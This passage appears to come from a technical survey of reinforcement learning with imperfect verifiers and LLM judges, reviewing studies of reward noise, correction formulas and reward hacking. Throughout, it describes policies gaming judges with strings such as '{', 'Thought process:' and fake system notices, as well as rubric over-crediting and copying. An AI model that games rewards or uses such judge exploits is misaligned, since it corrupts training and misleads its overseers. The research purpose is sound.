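*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, even though J was only 0.2. It reached 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. The low starting accuracy suggests that the untrained model often failed to present its answer in the expected form, so some of the rise would come from learning to do so. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

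### When noise lowers the final accuracy

El Mansouri and colleagues found that random judging errors greatly reduced some models' accuracy but barely affected others'. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 52.6% on MATH, compared with 52.8% without noise. Qwen3-4B finished at 24.9%, compared with 52.2% without noise.

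El Mansouri and colleagues' theory gives one reason why noise can lower the final accuracy. With a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty, and random errors weaken the reward's effect. In their formula for GRPO, a policy that starts at 20% correct and has a penalty weight of 1 would settle at 68% with an error-free judge and at 41% with the example judge. With a weight of 0.1, both would settle above 99%, so the penalty should matter only when it is strong.

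Other features of the set-up probably contributed. The runs had a fixed length, so slower learning meant a lower final score. Training was also done without clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short test.

Unlike random errors, a wrong reference answer affects the same problem in the same way every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that studies using random flips don't capture this, since most verifiers in RLVR are fixed rules that always give the same verdict on the same answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the references for varying shares of the problems. On a problem with a wrong reference, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts a mistake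 that the policy already tends to make, so J for that problem is negative however accurate the verifier is elsewhere. The average score across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were.

Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples scored 5% to 12% lower than models trained on the corrected ones.

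Evidence from real judges also suggests that J alone is not enough to predict whether training will help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, so the policy should have improved if the errors had been random.

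### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can adjust the rewards so that random errors cancel out on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

For the example judge, a YES becomes 1.32 and a NO becomes −0.67. Correct answers then earn an average of 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, just as they would with an error-free judge. But a wrong answer that the judge accepts still earns 1.32, and if J is close to zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies chance differences between batches.

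The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It can give each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − FNR), which are +0.162 and −0.838 for the example judge. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average of −J, so training makes wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for correct ones.

Standard GRPO would undo the backward correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant shift or scaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues get round this by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that an error-free judge would have produced. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to judging errors, which is

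[c × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − c) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

where c is the estimated share of correct answers.

The method was tested with real reward models, using measured error rates. In the Dr. GRPO runs on GSM8K, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On code, the gains were 1.5 points or less.

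Removing errors may not explain much of this improvement. In Dr. GRPO, the backward correction divides every advantage by J, and El Mansouri and colleagues used the same J for every problem. That is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty by the same factor, which a developer could do without measuring any errors. This scaling might also explain why, with artificial noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% while the run without noise reached only 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization.

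The GRPO runs have a different problem. El Mansouri and colleagues included a version that corrects the rewards but keeps the usual division by the standard deviation. By their own argument, this should be identical to no correction, yet accuracy with one reward model was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. If the code matches the formulas, this 3.7-point difference is due to chance, and it is larger than the 2.7- and 2.8-point gains they report for the full correction.

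Cai and colleagues' forward correction had its best result when a rule-based checker rejected correct answers because of their format. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small LLM verifier. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

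Both corrections assume one error rate for all correct answers and another for all wrong answers. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction with half of the reference answers wrong, and it did no better than plain GRPO, even with the true error rates. You can't tell from an average rate which problems have a wrong reference. On those problems the update points the wrong way, and rescaling it by a positive number doesn't reverse it.

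### Why random rewards improved some Qwen models

A reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi note that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

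Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they think strengthens habits the model already has. This model often solves problems by writing code, and it does better when it writes code more often. Others have objected that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gain.

Another explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculation problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random or wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

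Memorization may not fully explain why random rewards sometimes help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that they also improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on some logic tasks that the models were already good at, but not on harder ones. It concludes that the effect depends on how well a model's existing abilities suit the task. Under either explanation, training brings out something the model could already do, and the reward contributes little information.

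Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, a model trained on the rest did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

This weakens the evidence for noise tolerance from Qwen's mathematics models on older benchmarks. If random rewards can produce 21 of the 29 points, a noisy judge that comes close to the clean result may have contributed very little. The problem could be widespread, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Two experiments are less affected because they include the control this evidence needs, a run in which the reward carries no information. Rad and colleagues' Qwen model gained only 0.6 points on code when J was zero, and Lv and colleagues'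 did not learn with half of the questions flipped.

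## How a training run finds and amplifies a judge's error

A policy can learn to trigger a judge's error only if the error depends on what the policy writes, rather than occurring at random. If a judge accepts a lone "{" on most problems, each undeserved reward makes the policy more likely to write "{" on every other problem too, so the effects add up instead of cancelling out. A few hundred of these rewards can be enough for such an error to take over a training run.

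### From a chance response to most of the output

Now and then, the policy produces a response that the judge wrongly accepts. How often this happens depends on what Lyu and colleagues call exposure, which is the share of the policy's responses that follow a pattern, multiplied by the judge's FPR for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the undeserved rewards that the pattern earns per step. Suppose that a step has 256 responses, that 4% of them follow the pattern, and that the judge accepts 60% of those:

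256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6

If the judge always accepted a pattern but the policy wrote it only once in 100,000 responses, the pattern would earn a reward about once every 400 steps.

A reward changes the policy more when the judge accepts fewer of the other responses in the group. If the judge accepts only one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each has an advantage of about 0.7. (These figures follow Lyu and colleagues' software, which calculates the standard deviation slightly differently from the earlier formula. That formula would give 2.6 and 0.8.) On a hard problem, most real attempts fail, so an accepted "{" is often the only accepted response in its group and gets the larger advantage.

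The judge also rejects some responses that follow the pattern, and those make the pattern less likely. If the judge accepts a share f of the responses that follow the pattern and a share q of all responses, the pattern's average advantage is about

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the pattern's average advantage is +0.96 on hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% of responses overall, and −0.08 on easy problems, where it accepts 64%. On the easy problems, the policy gets more reward by attempting a solution, so training makes the pattern slightly rarer.

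When the advantage is positive, the pattern grows faster as it becomes more common, because it appears in more groups and each reward adds more to its share of the output. While the pattern is rare, its growth is roughly proportional to the square of its share, much as in the equation for random errors, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If it takes 200 steps to go from 0.1% of responses to 0.2%, it takes another 100 to reach 0.4% and another 50 to reach 0.8%. The average reward barely changes for most of that time and then rises sharply.

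The same process can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. A trait can become more common just because it tends to appear in responses that score well, even if it has nothing to do with why they score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that these changes follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it is associated with reproductive success. In language models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched how traits actually changed.

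### Predicting which error the policy will exploit

A judge may accept a dozen meaningless responses, but a policy will usually exploit only one or two of them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which one the policy exploits first. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and they tested the 14 responses from their audit of judges, including "{", "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer was correct.

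The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems), so the researchers raised the frequencies artificially. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some of them with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the patterns' shares of the examples, so that each pattern made up 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. They set these shares without regard to how often the judges accepted each pattern, which let them separate the effect of frequency from that of the FPR.

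They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs. Twenty-four runs combined each of four judges with hard and easy problems and all three versions of the policy. Nine more runs, all on hard problems, used three other judges held back to test whether the results carried over. The last three were controls without seeded patterns. The untrained policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted responses of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

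The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest FPR in 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest frequency.

The FPR is nearly as good as exposure at predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all, which is an easier question. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the FPR and 84.7% for frequency. Ranking patterns by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was right 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

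Seeding 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal training data. Six further runs each used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the FPR or the frequency, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

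| Judge | Pattern | Share of responses before training | FPR | Undeserved rewards per step | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | Claim that the answer can be proved | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that the answer can be proved | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
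| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation starts. In the main runs, exploitation did not start within 300 steps for any pattern that earned fewer than 1.92 undeserved rewards per step. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation started. The first pattern exploited in each run had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. For the example with six rewards per step, the fitted curve predicts that exploitation starts at about step 43. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation started at 62% to 73% of the predicted time.

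A pattern that stays rare for 300 steps could still spread in a longer run. Extending the same curve beyond the data suggests that a pattern with 0.5 rewards per step would spread at about step 575. Even at the natural frequencies, which would give at most 0.03 rewards per step, it would spread at roughly 10,000 steps, about the length of DeepSeek's main run. This extrapolation is very rough. If the policy is also getting better at mathematics, the average acceptance rate rises, which may remove the pattern's advantage before it spreads.

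### Hard problems, patches and later takeovers

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy exploited patterns only on hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, it exploited a pattern on the hard problems and none on the easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns that should have earned 9.4 rewards per step did not spread.

The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so a difference in false positive rate can't explain the gap. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. The rest of the group therefore scored lower on hard problems, which made an accepted pattern's advantage about 2.6 times as large there. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

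In four more runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the FPR did so in none. Blocking the pattern with the highest FPR did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. When the researchers blocked the pattern exploited first in the original run, the policy exploited another one instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

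Exposure wrongly predicted that the policy would exploit the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt, and it never spread. A score that subtracts the overall acceptance rate, like the formula above, was slightly better than exposure at predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern, and equally good at identifying the first pattern.

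The policy may not end up with the pattern it exploits first. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, for example, the policy exploited "{" from step 40, and "Thought process:" from step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other. This judge accepts "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Once "{" fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches 69%, so "{" no longer has an advantage but "Thought process:" still does. The second pattern can only take over if the policy keeps producing it. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the output by the time the first filled most of a group, and the first one stayed.

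All of this evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of that policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Larger policies might find patterns that none of the 14 detectors covers. The experiments are good evidence that frequency matters as well as the FPR, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary run would go wrong, because none of the three unseeded control runs did.

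### Runs that collapsed without seeding

Other groups have seen policies find such errors without any help. Zhao and colleagues discovered the master keys this way when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its distance from the starting policy rose sharply. When they then gave the policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

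The policy may have found this pattern easily because models often begin solutions with such phrases, so it only had to learn to stop there. The run used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, so the problem isn't specific to GRPO. The run also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but this didn't prevent the problem.

Huang and colleagues saw a collapse with a judge that fine-tuning had improved on a fixed set of answers. The precision of the judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had risen from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted had risen from 49% to 62%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs, using either the original or the fine-tuned judge to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions to provide a gold reward.

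With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward surged above the gold reward near iteration 450, and the gold reward later fell steeply. The policy was writing single symbols such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. With the original judge, the two rewards stayed close. Training with the fine-tuned judge led to the same divergence on two other training sets.

| Training data | When the rewards separated | Test | Score with rule-based checker alone | Score with fine-tuned judge added |
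|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | About iteration 450 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Step 400 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | About step 200 | GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out most of the damage. With the original judge, the DeepScaleR run reached 57.3. On GPQA-Diamond, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge ended slightly below the 36.4 it scored before training.

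Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. The original judge accepted "{" much less often than the fine-tuned one, so the same policy would have earned far fewer rewards from it. When Lyu and colleagues trained seeded policies against both judges on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

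Batch size may also help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy found "{" without seeding. Each of their iterations had 8,192 responses, 32 times as many as each of Lyu and colleagues' steps. Even if Huang and colleagues' policy had produced the 14 patterns as rarely as the unseeded 1.5-billion-parameter model did, at least one would have appeared in more than half of the iterations. A larger batch makes the policy much less likely to never try the pattern, but it wouldn't make exploitation 32 times as fast, because it also dilutes the effect of each response.

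Whether a run collapses can also depend on chance. Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy ten times on the same 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge and changing only the random seed. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses among the run's 8,000. Five of the 10 runs on MATH collapsed, as did 3 of 10 on GSM8K. About 88% of the false positives were empty responses. Others imitated the text that surrounds a chatbot conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

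A stronger policy, with 7 billion parameters, did somewhat better. In three runs, the same judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 of its wrong responses, all below the threshold of 200, and 85% of the rewards went to correct answers. This policy solved more problems, so it had less to gain from an empty response, but it still kept receiving some rewards for wrong answers.

Li and colleagues also tried General-Verifier as the judge, and all five runs collapsed. The policy's solutions stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up the missing answers and accepted them. Huang and colleagues had used the same judge as a backup to a rule-based checker, with a larger policy, and saw no sign of reward hacking. The same judge can evidently work in one set-up and fail in another. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different training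 recipes, and that more frequent hacking at the start doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier surge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in a judge and found that the time until hacking began also varied widely with the bias.

### Errors that delay, stall or destroy learning

Exploiting an error doesn't always ruin the policy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known errors to an otherwise perfect checker and compared the results. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so they could always compute the true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each, with 256 responses per step. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

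| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
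| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

False negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat words, which confused the language detector. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but they learned it later.

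Training plateaus when rewards are too easy to get. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the policy had little to learn from.

The policy put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise normal solutions, which were mostly correct. But with "python", it stopped doing the arithmetic and wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented output.

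Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that the starting policy's responses containing the trigger would have under an error-free checker. It is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than other responses to the same problems. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a certain three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

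| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Training plateaued with phrases that were correlated with good work. "Reason step by" was common and correlated with bad work because it comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also correlated with bad work but was less common. The policy stopped using it before it could spread, and training went almost as well as with an error-free checker. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with much rarer ones.

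By this measure, the master keys are about as harmful as a trigger can be. A response that consists only of "Thought process:" is never correct, so a policy that learns to give this response stops solving problems.

Youden's J would not have predicted these outcomes. The checker with the "python" error never rejects a correct answer, so its J is 1 − FPR, which can't be negative. According to the equation for random errors, the policy should have kept improving, or at worst stopped learning. Instead its accuracy fell to almost zero. The policies trained with the checker that rejected English learned even though that checker's J was close to zero at the start.

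The equation fails because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. With the "python" error, every wrong answer containing the word earned the reward, and no other wrong answer did. An ordinary attempt earned it only when it was correct, which at first was about one time in five. Writing fake programs therefore earned far more reward than doing arithmetic, even though every correct answer still got full reward. J also depends on the answers being judged as well as on the judge, so it changes as the policy changes.

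A lower FPR didn't guarantee a better result either. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearly correct answers and made it accept errors only above or only below the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle, while errors on one side push the policy to aim too high or too low.

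The outcomes were similar across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they depended on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model Lyu and colleagues used, never wrote "python" during training, so an error that would have rewarded the word every time had no effect.

Real judges rarely accept a pattern every time. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy hardly exploited the error. That limit may not be safe for other tasks, since on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems the policy exploited a pattern that the judge accepted 61% of the time. The results probably differ because the arithmetic policies soon learned to earn more than half of the available rewards with correct answers, while the judges on the hard problems were accepting only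 about a fifth of all responses.

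## Rubric judges and open-ended answers

Many requests, such as those for medical advice or an overview of a research field, have no single correct answer for a judge to use as a reference. Developers often give each of these prompts a rubric, which is a list of criteria. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the training software combines the verdicts into one reward.

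### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion k has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should have and negative for something it should avoid. The verdict g is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion describes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the right dose and −2 for recommending needless surgery. An answer with the right drug, the wrong dose and no surgery scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly accepts the dose, the answer scores 1.

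One wrong verdict changes this reward less than it would a yes-or-no reward, but GRPO can magnify the change. If 15 of 16 answers have the same score and the other scores slightly higher because the judge wrongly marked one criterion as met, that answer gets the full advantage of +3.87, however small the criterion's weight.

Real rubrics can be long and oddly specific. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints one from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of the 16 criteria require a brief answer that stays on the age range. Others are hard to meet together in a brief answer: they require a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two names for the condition, each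 used at least twice.

Training on such a reward can go wrong if the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters.

### Criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first compared possible training judges with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives errors as a share of all verdicts.

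| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The false positive rate is higher than these figures because its denominator includes only the criteria that an answer fails to meet. Other figures in the paper suggest that the untrained policy failed about 70% of the medical criteria. If so, the false positive rate in medicine was about 15% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Judges make more errors on harder criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite the RubricEval benchmark, on which 18 judges had a balanced accuracy of 56% to 85% on the harder half of disputed criteria, where guessing would get 50%.

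Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge since the last check that all three frontier models rejected. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes this a cautious estimate.

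With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed steeply while the frontier models' reward levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close, and the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

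The share could have risen without GPT-4o-mini becoming less accurate, because once a policy stops making real progress, few of its new credits are deserved and errors make up more of them. Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, are better evidence of harm. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

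GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, and in 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or only the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The most common single error was crediting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, even though the instructions required the answer to meet every part. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

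Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other model. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers per prompt, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

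The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the frontier models' reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising until about the end, so it gave no sign that training should stop. But the gap depends on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a poor one.

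### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge greatly reduced the first problem but did not solve the second. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical policy before and after training with this judge. The models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Overall quality in medicine fell about twice as far when the policy was trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge.

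The content of the rubrics is a likely reason. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. None of the criteria in these datasets had a negative weight, so a false statement lowered the score only if a criterion happened to check it.

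This comparison has no human ratings of overall quality, and judges without a rubric have biases too, perhaps including one against long answers. HealthBench scores can't show whether the answers got worse overall, because HealthBench is also a rubric and puts 76% of its weight on things to include. The rising HealthBench score and the falling overall rating could both be accurate measurements of different things.

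*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this uncertainty with a task in which a program can score every explanation exactly. One reward checked only whether the evidence cited in an explanation was sufficient to support the decision. The policy learned to cite more than it needed, in one case eight features when only three determined the outcome. The reward it trained on reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The check made no mistakes, but it didn't penalize irrelevant evidence. When an LLM judge scored the whole explanation instead, the policy cited fewer features and its true score rose to 0.865, even though the judge was fallible.

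Rewarding legal citations can go wrong in much the same way. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a policy earned an extra reward for citing authentic statutes, and its citations per answer rose from an average of 3.18 to 12.46. Mentions of each correct and relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87. Both figures roughly quadrupled, which suggests that the policy mostly repeated citations to the same statutes.

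For questions answered from retrieved documents, a common criterion is that the documents support every sentence. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize a reward based on this criterion. Without other safeguards, the policy copied more of its text from the documents. Copying raises the reward because a copied sentence is almost always supported, even if it doesn't answer the question.

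When training penalized copying, the policy switched to another shortcut, declining to answer. Copying fell from 38.8% before training to 11.8%, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 64.5% of questions, and correct answers fell from 45.5% to 20.2%. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level but led to shorter, emptier answers and more refusals. Because all the sentences in an answer share one advantage, GRPO hardly distinguished between them. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of those properly grounded in the documents and 58.8% of the empty ones. The paper therefore proposes giving credit to individual sentences.

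A reward can also combine support with coverage, meaning how much of the needed information an answer contains. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) tests this for customer support, using

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

where precision is the extent to which the retrieved evidence supports the answer. An answer with perfect precision but 10% coverage gets only 0.18, so saying almost nothing no longer pays. The final agent had the lowest rate of unsupported text answers of the systems compared, at 8.6%, and also answered most often. Its reward had other parts too, including one for consulting the right documents, so the F1 score can't take all the credit.

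Training results also depend on who writes the rubric and what they base it on. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when trained on rubrics based on reference answers. In another study they cite, incomplete rubrics lowered a policy's score gradually, but reversing the criteria cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

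### How long a policy takes to find a judge's bias

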